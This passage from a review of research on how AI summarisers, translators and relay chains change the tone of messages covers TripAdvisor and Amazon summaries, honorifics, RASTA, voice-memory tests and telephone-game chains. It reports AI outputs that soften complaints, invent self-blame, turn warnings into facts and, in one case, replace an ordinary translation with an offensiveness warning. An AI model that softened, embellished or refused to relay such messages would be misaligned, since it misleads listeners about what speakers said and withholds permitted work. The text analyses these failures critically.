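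Protecting specific source words avoids that problem. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (2025) proposes this for journalists' morally charged wording, which conveys a judgement about people or events. Its method kept more of that wording than existing approaches, without reducing the summaries' overall quality. A similar method might keep "disappointed" in the tablet summary, but it would need another way to detect the anger in "third time", because neither word is emotional.

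### Hotel summaries on TripAdvisor

A company's summariser may behave differently from a small model with a researcher's prompt. In *Soft Deception by Design*, Quan and Shen (2026) studied the AI summaries that the travel site TripAdvisor shows its users. In November 2025 they collected the summaries for 905 hotels in 21 American cities, along with 96,630 reviews from the previous twelve months, about 107 per hotel. They scored every text for sentiment with VADER and subtracted the average score of each hotel's reviews from the score of its summary.

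The summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The gap of 0.23 is 1.3 times the standard deviation of the gaps, a very large effect. The gap was widest, at up to 0.45, for hotels with about 2.5 to 3 stars, and shrank toward zero for five-star hotels. It was also wider for hotels with few reviews. Quan and Shen conclude that AI summaries soften negative feedback where consumers most need accurate information, and they suggest that the US Federal Trade Commission investigate.

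Their conclusion may be right, but VADER could produce much of this pattern even if every summary were fair. Its compound score levels off near 1, and six uses of "good" are enough to reach 0.95. A summary that condenses a year of opinions into one paragraph may well contain more such words than a typical review.

The comparison also sets one summary's score against the average score of many reviews. A furious review scores strongly negative and lowers the average a good deal. The same complaint, mentioned in a summary among several compliments, barely changes the summary's score.

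An invented example can separate these two effects. Suppose a satisfied guest's word scores add up to 8, for a compound score of 0.90, and a dissatisfied guest's add up to −4, for a compound score of −0.72. A fair summary has the same balance of positive and negative words as the reviews combined. Its total equals the average review's in the third column of the table and is twice that in the last column.

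| Satisfied guests | Average score of the reviews | Fair summary | Fair summary, double the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| 20% | −0.39 | −0.38 | −0.64 |

When 90% of guests are satisfied, the reviews average 0.74 and the longer summary scores 0.96. That gap of 0.22 is about as large as the one on TripAdvisor, even though the summary has exactly the right balance. The gap is also small for the best hotels and large for those in the middle, as Quan and Shen found. It disappears or reverses for the worst hotels.

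These numbers don't show that TripAdvisor's summaries are fair, because the totals are made up and different ones would move the peak. They also don't explain why the gap is wider for hotels with few reviews. Quan and Shen suggest that a model with little evidence defaults to its usual positive wording. Another possible reason is that the summaries also draw on older reviews, which would matter more where recent ones are scarce.

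Quan and Shen got the same result with a different statistical test, with only the latest six months of reviews, and across cities and price tiers. None of these checks addresses the problem, because they all compare the same kinds of VADER scores.

A better control would have people summarise the same reviews at the same length as TripAdvisor's summaries, with instructions to include praise and complaints in proportion. If VADER also scored those at 0.94, the gap would come from VADER. If they scored clearly lower, the AI summaries would be softening the reviews. A version without human writers would draw random opinions from each hotel's reviews until they matched the summary's length and number of emotional words, score the result, and repeat this many times.

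### How the choice of themes changes the tone

A summary can describe every theme accurately and still give the wrong overall impression, because that impression also depends on which themes are chosen. According to *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* (Zhai and Ching, 2026), Amazon's system chooses themes by extracting the keywords that reviewers mention most often. It then classifies each mention as positive or negative, ignoring reviews that contain none of the keywords. Finally, a small language model turns the results into a paragraph.

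Zhai and Ching argue that this gives fake reviews extra weight. People who write reviews for money tend to praise the same general merits, while real customers describe their own varied experiences. In an archived set of Amazon reviews, the probable fakes were longer than other reviews, more similar to one another, and more positive than genuine reviews with the same rating. When Zhai and Ching grouped the reviews by theme, 50% of the probable fakes fell into a group, compared with 42% of the genuine reviews.

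They then looked at the summaries of 16,921 products on sale in September 2025. They couldn't identify fake reviews directly, so they used grades from RateBud, a website that estimates how credible a product's reviews are. They had GPT-4.1 predict from each summary paragraph the quality a consumer would expect, on the star-rating scale. Among products from outside sellers, summaries were about 0.09 stars more positive, relative to the product's average rating, when the RateBud grade was poor than when it wasn't.

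This difference is small, but it could affect a close choice because Amazon ratings vary so little (half of the products had between 4.3 and 4.6 stars). RateBud's grades also depend partly on the text of the reviews. If the site gives poor grades to products with repetitive reviews, it isn't surprising that more of those products' reviews share a keyword.

The paper's other comparison avoids this problem. Amazon rarely buys fake reviews for products it sells itself, and the summaries for those products were about 0.07 stars less positive, relative to their ratings, than those for other sellers' products. The difference disappeared among products costing more than $100. Zhai and Ching expected this, because a seller who buys a fake review usually has to refund the product's price. Expensive and cheap products also differ in other ways, but few of those differences would make the effect disappear.

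After Amazon introduced the summaries in 2023, the sales ranks of products with poor RateBud grades also improved by around 20% compared with those of other products. The two groups' ranks had followed similar trends until then, which makes the summaries a plausible cause.

The same process could mute genuine complaints. One guest might find bedbugs, another get food poisoning and a third lose a suitcase, while forty others mildly praise the breakfast. The three unhappy guests may be equally angry, but their complaints share no keyword. A summary built on common themes would mention the breakfast and might omit all three complaints, even if it didn't soften the wording of any review.

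### Whether summaries become neutral or positive

The results of the laboratory test and the TripAdvisor study seem to conflict. Alessa and colleagues found that positive reviews sometimes became neutral, while Quan and Shen found that summaries of mostly positive reviews became more positive. Flattening alone can't explain both, since it should have lowered the scores of the hotel summaries.

The tasks differed, however. Each laboratory summary covered one person's review, so a reviewer's complaint was part of the text the model had to condense. A hotel summary covers about a hundred people's opinions, and a model that reports only the majority view will leave out the unhappy minority. The same model could quite possibly flatten the tone of individual reviews and make a large set seem too positive.

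The measures also differed. Alessa and colleagues used a three-way label, which could not have detected a warm review becoming warmer because the review would already be labelled positive. VADER's score rises with the number of positive words, even bland ones.

Zhai and Ching's data allow a third comparison, between summaries and star ratings. Their regressions imply that the typical Amazon summary reads about a quarter of a star worse than the product's average rating. This is closer to the laboratory result than to TripAdvisor's, but it isn't strong evidence of understatement. Customers give five stars very freely, and GPT-4.1 may predict that rating only for more enthusiastic text.

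The evidence that models flatten individual reviews therefore seems stronger than the evidence that deployed summaries inflate sentiment. Running both measures on both sets of texts would help settle the matter and would require no new data.

### Emotion in summaries of conversations

Xiang, Neerincx and Tan (2026), in *Dialogue Summarization with Emotion Dynamics Using Topic- and Participant-Centric Decomposition*, tried to measure whether summaries preserve how feelings change as people in a conversation respond to one another. A meeting that starts tense and ends in laughter is different from one that does the reverse, even if the average sentiment is the same.

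They used recordings of 26 four-person meetings and 150 performed dialogues between two people. Each utterance had one of seven labels, such as neutral, frustration or anger, and each speaker's labels formed a sequence, with repeats removed. Llama 3.1 8B then read each summary and extracted the sequence of emotions that it gave for each speaker. One of the scores compares the two sequences:

similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one sequence into the other) / (length of the longer sequence)

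Suppose a speaker goes from neutral to frustration, then anger, then back to neutral. If the summary includes only frustration and then anger, it omits two of the four emotions, and the similarity is 0.5.

Brief summaries of long meetings are almost certain to score poorly on this measure. Speakers in the meetings changed emotion about 20 times on average, so a summary that correctly named three of a typical speaker's emotions would score at most about 0.14. Nearly all of these changes, as labelled by an automatic recogniser, were between neutral and happiness, and few readers would want a summary to record each one.

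Another score compares how often each change of emotion occurs in the conversation and in the summary, which makes it less sensitive to length. The table gives this score for summaries by Llama 3.1 8B, along with a score for how much the summary helps a language model fill in missing words in the transcript.

| What the model received | Emotion, meetings | Emotion, performed dialogues | Content, meetings | Content, performed dialogues |
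|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.167 | 0.203 | 0.072 | 0.089 |
| Transcript and an instruction to preserve the emotions | 0.223 | 0.197 | 0.063 | 0.082 |
| Transcript with emotion labels | 0.183 | 0.287 | 0.067 | 0.080 |
| Both the labels and the instruction | 0.295 | 0.313 | 0.065 | 0.081 |

The instruction alone helped with the meetings but not with the performed dialogues, where most of the improvement came from the labels. Using the instruction and labels together worked best for both kinds of conversation. Asking a small model to keep the emotions may therefore not be enough when it has only a transcript, without the speakers' voices and faces.

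The gains from the labels are partly circular, though. The researchers scored the summaries against the same labels they had given the model, so it could score higher just by repeating them. No people judged the summaries, and Llama 3.1 8B extracted the emotions from text it had written itself.

The content scores hardly changed when the emotion scores rose, and if anything fell slightly. A developer who checked only the content could not tell which of these summaries kept the speakers' emotions.

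Xiang and colleagues in effect treat lost emotion as an error, since missing emotions lower their scores. Their labels don't cover how strong an emotion is or what the speaker intends. Mild irritation and fury can both count as anger, and the label "frustration" fits a manager who says "Fine, do it your way" whether the manager is agreeing, giving up or issuing a warning.

*DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) defines ten kinds of error in summaries of conversations. Annotators looked for these errors in Llama 3.3 70B's summaries of 192 conversations between a person and an AI assistant. At least 70% of the summaries contained something the conversation did not support, and 30% left out a speaker's entire turn.

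Several of the ten categories overlap with changes of intent, though none is for lost emotion or tone. "Changed meaning" includes exaggeration, which covers some dramatising, and also questions that become statements. "Extrinsic context" covers invented motives, as when a summary adds that someone asked for a recipe "probably because they were hungry". "Viewpoint distortion", which occurred in 21% of the summaries, means reporting a speaker's statement as fact. In one example, the assistant says it is looking for a recipe, and the summary states that it began to look. A summary could distort a company's promise in a similar way by changing "the agent said a refund was on its way" to "the agent issued a refund".

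Softening is harder to catch under this scheme. If a summary kept every detail of the phone customer's complaint but lost the anger, the only category that might apply is "missed conversation", which covers any missing information. Annotators found that error in 73% of the summaries, and Ramnath and colleagues call the category extremely harsh. Even if an annotator counted the missing anger, it would be grouped with many trivial omissions.

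Ramnath and colleagues also describe an earlier scheme for classifying errors in summaries of interviews and meetings, which includes errors of tense and modality (words such as "may" and "must"). Changing "will cancel" to "may cancel" would count as an error under this scheme, but reporting the threat without the speaker's anger would not.

Conversations with an AI assistant about recipes and television are also an easy test, because the speakers are seldom desperate or furious. A consultation with a doctor would be a harder test. If a patient says "I can't go on like this" and the note reads "patient reports ongoing pain", the next doctor to read it may not think to ask whether the patient is safe.

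## Translation and spoken delivery

Translation replaces all of a speaker's words, whereas a summary can quote a customer's complaint directly and a model relaying African American English can keep the speaker's grammar. The new language may also require the model to choose a level of respect or closeness that the source left open.

### Why no translation is neutral

Hindi has two ordinary ways to say "She is a doctor". "Ve chikitsak hain" expresses respect for the doctor and "vaha chikitsak hai" doesn't, and the grammar has no form in between. A model translating from English has to pick one, although the English sentence doesn't show which one the speaker would have used.

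Japanese verb forms also express respect, formality and social distance. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a test of translation between Japanese and English, notes that English has no grammatical equivalent, so systems that translate from English often produce Japanese that is too casual or misuses honorifics.

A literal translation into English can also mislead. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* gives the example of a manager who asks whether a report will be ready by 5 p.m. An American employee might answer "No", while a Japanese colleague might signal hesitation with a phrase that literally means "It is possible." An American manager who reads those words will probably expect the report on time.

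Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings*, tested how often models choose respectful forms in Hindi and Bengali. For comparison, they had GPT-4o label the forms in 10,000 Wikipedia articles in each language. GPT-4o and five open models then wrote short English paragraphs about invented figures and translated those paragraphs.

GPT-4o used respectful forms in 56.1% of its Hindi translations when the figure had a name. The paper compares this with 86.6% for Hindi Wikipedia, but elsewhere it gives 86.6% as the Bengali rate and 77.9% as the Hindi one. The second version fits the paper's breakdown by gender, in which Hindi articles use respectful forms for about 82% of male figures and 68% of female ones. GPT-4o's rate was therefore probably about 22 percentage points below Hindi Wikipedia's, not 30. The same mix-up affects the finding that models often used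 more respectful forms than Wikipedia in Bengali, because that comparison used 77.9%.

The gap between men and women matters because models learn from text like this. A model that learned this pattern would use the respectful form more often when translating "He is a doctor" than "She is a doctor", though the English speaker made no such distinction. But the right rate of respectful forms is hard to determine. In a small follow-up by Mukherjee and colleagues, native speakers differed over which form they would use for the same figure. The speaker's choice would depend on their regard for the doctor, and unless the context makes that clear, a model's choice is a guess.

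### Politeness, intimacy and formality

Havaldar and colleagues measured how well translation keeps style across seven languages. Native speakers had labelled discussions between Wikipedia editors for politeness, Yahoo Answers posts for formality, and social media posts for intimacy (whether they suit strangers or people who are close). Six systems translated these texts with no instructions about style.

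Style alignment is the correlation between the style scores of source texts and their translations. Google Translate had the highest average, at 0.58. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 came close, while the smaller Gemma 7B and NLLB did much worse. These systems are old now, and current models may do better.

One of the failures is a clear case of normalising. A Portuguese speaker warns a friend, in very informal language, that a man won't leave his partner for her. GPT-4's English version, which begins "Don't be under the illusion", keeps the advice but no longer sounds like a friend talking. Its formality score is 1.0, compared with 0.0 for the source.

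Alignment was generally worst for translations into Japanese, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. GPT-4's alignment for politeness was 0.61 when translating into English and 0.39 into Japanese. The scorers for the two languages were about equally accurate, so measurement error probably doesn't explain the difference. For intimacy, GPT-4 scored 0.64 into English and 0.29 into Portuguese, but the Portuguese scorer's typical error was nearly twice the English scorer's, which may explain part of the gap.

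Havaldar and colleagues also report that translations cluster around neutral politeness. They compared texts by native speakers of Spanish, Japanese and Chinese with English texts that models translated into those languages. The first two columns of figures give the standard deviations they found.

| Language | Native texts | Translations from English | Spread that bunching by the scorer could produce |
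|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Japanese | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Chinese | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

In every language, the translations vary less in politeness than the native texts. This may not be flattening, because the native texts and the translations are different messages. If the English editors were less often very rude or very polite than the Japanese ones, even perfect translations would vary less.

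The scorers could also be responsible, because their scores bunch toward the average and so vary less than human labels do. The paper doesn't say whether the native figures come from human labels or from the scorer. If they are human labels, the scorer's known error predicts roughly this spread:

spread of scores = √(spread of labels² − typical error²)

The last column of the table gives the expected spread if the scorer is well calibrated and the translations' true spread equals the native one. It nearly matches the observed spread in Spanish and Chinese, and only the Japanese translations are clearly flatter than expected. If the native figures also come from the scorer, this explanation fails and the flattening is more likely to be real.

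### How RASTA works

To keep more of the style, Havaldar and colleagues developed RASTA (Retrieval-Augmented STylistic Alignment), which shows the model how native speakers express the same level of politeness. For a slightly rude English message going into Japanese, it works like this:

1. Average the embeddings of slightly rude texts by native Japanese speakers.
2. Translate slightly rude English texts into Japanese in the ordinary way, and average the embeddings of those translations.
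3. Subtract the second average from the first. The result represents how native texts differ from translated ones at this level of politeness.
4. Add that difference to the embedding of the new message, and find the five native Japanese texts closest to the result.
5. Give the model the message, the five texts as examples and the message's politeness score, and ask for a translation with the same score.

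The table gives GPT-4's average style alignment with a plain prompt, with a prompt that asked it to preserve the style, and with RASTA.

| Style | Plain prompt | Asked to preserve style | RASTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Intimacy | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Formality | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

Simply asking helped a good deal, and for intimacy it achieved most of RASTA's gain. RASTA's further gains are hard to attribute to the examples, because its prompt also includes the source's style score, and success is measured by how well the translation's score correlates with that score. Testing a version with the score but no examples would show how much the embedding steps add.

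RASTA also widened the spread of politeness in GPT-4's translations, from 0.14 to 0.18 in Spanish, 0.10 to 0.13 in Japanese and 0.10 to 0.15 in Chinese. This is better evidence of flattening than the comparison with native texts, because the same scorer was used for both sets of translations. It suggests that plain translation had lost some of the range in politeness, although RASTA might instead have exaggerated the style of some messages.

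Bilingual raters slightly preferred RASTA to prompting for the style. The majority chose RASTA for 55 of 90 texts on politeness and 57 of 90 on formality. The raters had been told that some translations would add or change information to reflect the politeness better, which may have made them more forgiving of additions.

RASTA raised the smaller Llama model's alignment for formality from 0.44 to 0.64, but its translation quality on the GEMBA metric fell from 93 to 73 out of 100. The model had copied information from the examples into its translations. These additions were a serious problem, because speakers are unlikely to accept statements they never made even if the translation matches their politeness better.

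### The same manner or the same effect

Under style alignment, a translation is faithful if it is as polite by Japanese standards as the source was by English ones. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* instead tested whether Japanese readers found the translation appropriate. American employees wrote five emails from a subordinate to a supervisor, including a request for more time and a refusal to attend an after-hours event. GPT-4.5 translated each email into Japanese once with each of three prompts, and 50 native speakers rated all fifteen translations from 1 to 7.

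| Prompt | Form of address | Appropriateness | Willingness to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks only for a translation | First name with a respectful suffix | 5.52 | 5.41 |
| Adds that the reader is a Japanese supervisor and asks for a respectful tone | Family name with a respectful suffix | 5.72 | 5.55 |
| Also explains Japanese business etiquette | Family name with a job title | 5.83 | 5.64 |

Both longer prompts produced more appropriate emails than the plain one. The difference between the two longer prompts could easily be chance, so one or two sentences about the reader may be nearly as useful as a lesson in etiquette. Translations from the plain prompt also scored well above the middle of the scale. Without any instruction, GPT-4.5 dropped most pronouns and used some honorific grammar, so its default was not a literal translation.

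Deference sometimes made the translations less accurate. The English email requesting more time explains that a colleague's data dashboard is out of date. With the longest prompt, the Japanese version adds a phrase meaning "my failure to check properly". The employee had apologised for any inconvenience but never said that the delay was her fault. The raters saw only the Japanese emails, so they couldn't object to this.

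The paper argues that a translation should have the intended social effect, even if that requires different wording. This is partly persuasive, because the employee means to be courteous and a translation her supervisor finds brusque would misrepresent her more than one with a few unfamiliar set phrases.

But an email can suit its reader without having the effect the writer intended. The longer prompts specified a polite tone suited to a subordinate, however polite the source was. An employee who had chosen to be curt would sound as deferential as everyone else, and her supervisor wouldn't learn that she was annoyed. All five test emails were courteous, so the study can't show how often this would happen.

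Keeping the speaker's relative politeness therefore seems a better standard for relayed messages than pleasing the listener. It allows new forms of address and formulas, and a curt message can stay curt. It rules out the added self-blame, which is a new claim about who caused the delay.

This standard is harder to apply than it sounds. An English email that begins "Dear Kenji" contains neither the family name nor the job title that a Japanese version would need, so a translation tool would have to look them up or ask.

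### Emotion in small models

In Wiśniewski and Czudy's back-translation test, three small models (EuroLLM, Aya Expanse and Gemma 2) translated English Reddit comments into five European languages and back. Emotion classifiers' F1 scores fell by 2.9 to 4.9 percentage points on average, depending on the model, prompt and classifier. EuroLLM preserved the emotions best, and losses were generally larger with Polish than with Spanish.

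The average understates the loss for anger. The largest losses in any single configuration were for desire (21.8 points), fear (17.5) and anger (15.7). With the best model and classifier, the loss for fear almost disappeared and desire lost about 2 points, but anger still lost nearly 10, more than any other emotion. The anger score fell in all five languages. A lower score doesn't show whether the comments became milder or expressed anger in ways the classifier missed.

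The test could also hide losses. If a model translates an English idiom word for word, a Polish reader may find it flat or baffling, yet the same model may translate it back into perfect English. Wiśniewski and Czudy cite a 2023 study of translation between Chinese and English in which Google Translate failed to preserve the original emotion in more than half of cases. That study examined a different system and different languages, but it also used a different method, human annotation.

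Asking the models to preserve the emotion, tone and intensity had almost no effect on the scores. EuroLLM improved by about 0.1 points at most, and the other two models scored slightly worse. The instruction did change the wording of the translation for 28% to 71% of the comments. EuroLLM translated one comment as "I'm so nervous!" with the plain prompt and "I am so angry!" with the added instruction.

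Gemma sometimes didn't translate at all. With the plain prompt, it replaced one comment with a warning that the phrase was offensive and best not translated directly, though it translated the abuse in full with the emotional prompt. A listener who got the warning would know that the speaker had been rude but not what she was angry about.

### Translated conversations

An interpreter should let two people understand each other and do what they set out to do. Haznitrama and Oh (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, tried to measure this for ten systems and four languages: Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean. Their main test used 5,624 scenes from film and television subtitles. For each scene, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a checklist of about sixteen yes-or-no questions and judged the translations against it.

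The questions covered meaning, then tone and purpose, and finally social fit, such as the right level of respect. All ten systems did best on meaning and worst on social fit. The table gives the average percentage of checks the systems passed for each language they translated into.

| Type of check | Indonesian | Bengali | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 84.4 | 85.3 | 83.2 | 69.9 |
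| Tone and purpose | 75.1 | 71.7 | 66.8 | 56.8 |
| Social fit | 66.0 | 67.9 | 55.6 | 51.4 |

The systems were particularly weak on casual speech in Arabic. In Korean, they did poorly with figurative language and with the verb endings that express emotion. In one example, an Indonesian character tells someone called Zhiya that they can't change the past. Google Translate's Korean version has the right meaning but a formal ending, which the judge found too cold for the line. It passed only 2 of 23 checks, but the standard metric CometKiwi scored it 0.895 out of 1.

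The judge's errors may explain some of the decline from meaning to social fit. Native speakers who checked a sample of its verdicts agreed with 75% of them. Their answers imply that its pass rates were 12 to 19 points too low in Indonesian, Korean and Bengali, with larger errors for tone and social fit than for meaning. However, the native speakers didn't see the source, so they may have passed translations that sounded natural but had the wrong tone.

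The Korean results need extra caution. *LoCar* (2026), a study of assistants in cars, found that model judges often confused two similar levels of polite Korean. The judges' agreement with people rose from 0.69 to 0.94 when a simple program first checked the verb endings. Ordinary translation metrics are no substitute for these checks. *BaatCheet* (2026), a collection of translated dialogues in Indian languages, found that such metrics don't fully capture honorific pronouns.

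No people took part in the conversations, so the study can't show whether real speakers would have achieved their aims. In the longer, six-turn tests, language models either played both speakers live or wrote the script in advance. A final checklist covered whether the conversation had reached its goal, whether the translations were consistent and whether the overall meaning had survived. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite passed 93% of these checks and the older system NLLB passed 41%. There is no separate figure for reaching the goal.

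Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations of a set of difficult scenes passed many more checks when its prompt included more context and guidance. They passed 40% of the checks when the model was given only the text and the two languages, 45% when it was also told who was speaking and why, 64% with instructions to consider things like purpose, audience and register, and 75% with a prompt that added notes on the two cultures. The model that wrote the checklists had similar notes, so part of the gain may come from telling the translator what it would be judged on.

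The smallest model, Tiny Aya, improved only from 26% to 30%. Small models also gained little from instructions in the other studies. An instruction to keep the style raised GPT-4's politeness alignment by 0.07 but Llama's by only 0.01, and instructions barely affected the small models in the Reddit test. Perhaps a model can follow an instruction about tone only if it can already produce several natural ways of saying the same thing in the other language.

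Haznitrama and Oh gave the three dedicated translation systems, including Google Translate, no context or instructions in the main test. Their low scores for tone may therefore reflect missing information as much as lack of skill. A person translating "You're late" into Korean would also want to know who the speaker was addressing, such as a child or a judge.

### What a transcript leaves out

Transcribing speech keeps the words but loses the pace, pitch, loudness and pauses, and often the sighs and laughs. Some voice assistants give the language model only a transcript, while others use models that take the audio directly.

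*VoiceLongMemEval* (Pahwa, Priye and Beedu, 2026) tests how much this loss matters when an assistant recalls an earlier conversation. If a user sighs and says in a flat voice, "That was an okay restaurant", an assistant with only the transcript will later report that the user found it okay. The benchmark has 316 questions of this kind about conversations that a language model wrote; 202 are directly about feelings or related preferences, and 114 are indirect, such as whether someone chose a change of plan or felt forced into it.

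The main test compares a plain transcript with one that includes notes on the delivery, such as "quick and light, laughs mid-sentence". The notes don't name emotions. Eight models answered 6% to 15% of the questions correctly from the plain transcript and 20% to 56% with the notes. Claude Opus 4.8 improved most, from 14.5% to 56.1%.

The scores for plain transcripts are low partly because Pahwa and colleagues, while writing the benchmark, revised or discarded questions that another model, Qwen2.5-72B, could answer from the words alone. The results therefore show that delivery can be decisive, but not how often it is in ordinary conversation, where an unhappy speaker may well also say what is wrong.

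A separate run compared different kinds of notes. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| What the model received | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 15.8 | 10.1 |
| Transcript with random emotion labels | 21.5 | 14.6 |
| Transcript with sounds such as laughs and sighs | 30.4 | 21.2 |
| Transcript with pace, pitch, loudness and pauses | 35.4 | 25.9 |
| Transcript with the intended emotion labels | 51.3 | 42.7 |
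| Transcript with descriptions of delivery | 57.6 | 47.8 |
| Transcript with detailed structured tags | 67.7 | 57.3 |
| Descriptions and an instruction to reason step by step | 76.6 | 70.9 |

Even random labels helped a little, so a small part of any gain may not come from the information in the notes. The last row suggests that the models often had the evidence they needed but didn't use it until the prompt made them reason for longer. So recording how someone spoke is not enough if the assistant then answers mainly from the words.

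The indirect questions depend less on delivery than their design suggests. A hint to consider how the user had spoken raised Opus's score on these questions from 17% to 56% with the transcript alone. With both the hint and the descriptions, it scored 63%. The hint adds no information about the user's delivery, so the transcript must contain clues that Opus had not used. On the direct questions, the hint raised the transcript score only from 19% to 27%, compared with 73% when Opus also had the descriptions.

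None of these results compares a system that keeps audio with one that keeps a transcript. The notes come from the script, so they are always right, whereas a real system would have to detect a sigh and describe it correctly. Pahwa and colleagues also ran a smaller test with synthetic speech, in which two audio models, Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, answered about 31% and 32% of the questions correctly from the audio.

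Those scores are higher than the 6% to 15% for plain transcripts, but the comparison would be unfair because the audio models heard only the relevant parts of the conversations and a more lenient judge marked their answers. The paper is also inconsistent about the size of the audio test, giving it as 316 questions in one place and 104 clips in another. Pahwa and colleagues rule out broad conclusions about audio and transcripts.

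Giving a model audio doesn't guarantee that it will take account of how the words are spoken, either. Pahwa and colleagues cite research in which audio models relied heavily on the words when these conflicted with the speaking style. A fair test would give one model the same natural recordings twice, once as sound and once as its own transcript, and ask the same questions each time. A third version, with notes the model wrote while listening, would show whether an assistant could discard the recording and still retain vocal details such as a sigh.

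## Messages passed through several models

When one assistant drafts a message and another summarises it for the recipient, the second model works only from the first one's output. Changes of tone too small to matter in one rewrite could then add up over several. Researchers study this with transmission chains, in which each participant retells or rewrites a text and passes the result to the next, as in the telephone game. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced the method in 1932 to study human retelling. Newer experiments use language models instead of people.

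### Attractors

An early study, *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024), started with 20 texts by people: ten news articles, five scientific abstracts and five social media comments. Each chain ran for 50 steps with the same instruction throughout: rephrase the text "without modifying its meaning", write a new text inspired by it, or continue it. At every step the researchers measured toxicity (a classifier's estimate of how likely the text is to be rude or disrespectful), positivity (the VADER score), reading difficulty and length.

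For each property, they then fitted a line that predicts the score after 50 steps from the score of the original text:

final = I + s × initial

If another 50 steps would change a text in the same way, the line can be applied again and again. As long as s is between −1 and 1, the score approaches a fixed value, which Perez and colleagues call the attractor:

position = I / (1 − s)

strength = 1 − s

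In an invented example where I is 0.3 and s is 0.4 for positivity, the attractor's position is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5 and its strength is 0.6. Each run of 50 steps removes 60% of the remaining distance to the attractor, so an angry text that starts at −0.8 would score −0.02 after 50 steps, 0.29 after 100 and 0.42 after 150. An enthusiastic text that starts at 0.9 would fall to 0.66 after 50 steps, so the chain flattens both texts. If the attractor were at 0.95 instead, the chain would soften nearly every text by making it more positive.

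Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, task and property, but this test is easy to pass, because any slope between −1 and 1 counts and scoring errors alone lower the slope. The comparison between tasks is more informative, with attraction weakest for rephrasing, stronger for taking inspiration and strongest for continuing the text. Attraction was probably 0.22 to 0.42 stronger for continuing than for rephrasing. In a separate test, the instructions ranged from allowing "very minor" changes to allowing "radical" ones, and attraction mostly grew with the freedom allowed.

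When the instruction was to rephrase, the spread of positivity scores stayed fairly close to that of the originals, but toxicity fell almost to zero. One veteran's original comment began "You are certainly no friend of mine" and called its target an "ignorant, arrogant, hypocritical blow-hard". After GPT-3.5 had rephrased it 50 times, it began "I need to end our friendship since you won't apologize". The accusation of arrogance remained, but a list of failings had replaced the name-calling, and the writer was now ending a friendship that the original said did not exist. When the instruction was to continue the text, the same comment led to a tribute to a dead friend.

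A single attractor can also describe the results poorly, as with both Llama 3 models, whose positivity scores split into two clusters. VADER may have contributed to the split, because it pushes the scores of longer, strongly worded texts toward −1 or 1. The six models tested, which also included GPT-4o mini and two from Mistral, are now old, so the measurements are weak evidence about current systems, but the method still works for newer ones.

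### A hundred steps

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, used a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, and longer chains. They passed each text through 100 steps and repeated this 100 times. At each step, they told the model to "share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent", which invites it to leave things out. Instructions can also bias a chain towards accuracy. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) cautions that telling models to transmit a message "as accurately as possible" may make them seem more faithful than they would be if simply asked to relay it.

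The first text was a 195-word news article about a plan to renovate libraries. After 100 steps it was about 50 words long and kept about 9 of 26 details. The city's name always survived, while hedges and attributed claims had a half-life of one step. In the source, a councilman who opposes the plan predicts cost overruns and mentions a parks project that went 40% over budget. In one final version, the library project faces "potential budget overruns of up to 40%". This version omits the councilman, presents his warning as a fact, and applies the parks project's figure to the libraries.

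Ghafouri and Ferrara also tested expressed certainty, using ten texts about artificial sweeteners that ranged from extremely hedged to extremely assertive. On a scale from 0 to 10, the distance between the least and most assertive texts shrank from 4.81 to 0.60 as both extremes moved toward the middle, and all ten texts ended near 4.4.

A third test used a text that attributed three views on data privacy to different people. On average, fewer than one of the three views remained by a keyword count, though a shorter text can mention every view and still contain fewer keywords. The model often described an abstract framework of "trade-offs" instead of people who disagreed. In texts with four political arguments, the two more persuasive arguments kept 25% of their key terms and the two weaker ones kept 14%. Arguments for and against the policy survived about equally well.

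To test emotional intensity, the researchers wrote five social media posts about leaving a job and moving to Seattle, ranging from a flat announcement to one that begins "I'M SHAKING." Another model rated their intensity from 1 to 7. The most intense post fell from 6.75 to 3.65 and the middle one from 4.02 to 3.17. The second most intense fell from 5.05 to 1.50, so it ended up sounding calmer than a post whose writer was only "looking forward to it". The most intense post still had the highest average rating, but correcting for the average loss could not restore the original order of the others.

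Five other posts about the same move each expressed a different emotion. The table gives the percentage of outputs that the judging model labelled with the original emotion. The last column gives the percentage after one extra step, in which Gemini shared the text with "a human reader" instead of another AI agent.

| Original emotion | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After the step for a human reader |
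|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 100 | 96 | 27 |
| Anger | 99 | 94 | 59 |
| Joy | 100 | 89 | 92 |
| Hope | 38 | 32 | 24 |
| Disgust | 16 | 4 | 1 |

The judge had to choose one of these five emotions and couldn't answer "neutral". An angry post could therefore become much milder and still count as preserved. The missing option also makes the disgust result hard to interpret. The judge labelled 61% of those outputs hopeful, but a bland sentence about starting a new job might get that label just because the other four fit it worse.

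The most striking result is in the last column. A single step addressed to a person removed far more anxiety than 100 steps addressed to other models, and most of the anxious posts became hopeful. On a scale from 1 (negative) to 7 (positive), their average rating rose to 5.14 from either 2.05 or 2.55, as Ghafouri and Ferrara report both figures. They conclude that the handover to a human may be the critical point for negative emotion. However, they used this instruction only on texts that had already been through 100 steps, and a fresh message full of specific worries might be harder to turn into a hopeful one.

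### How readers judged the results

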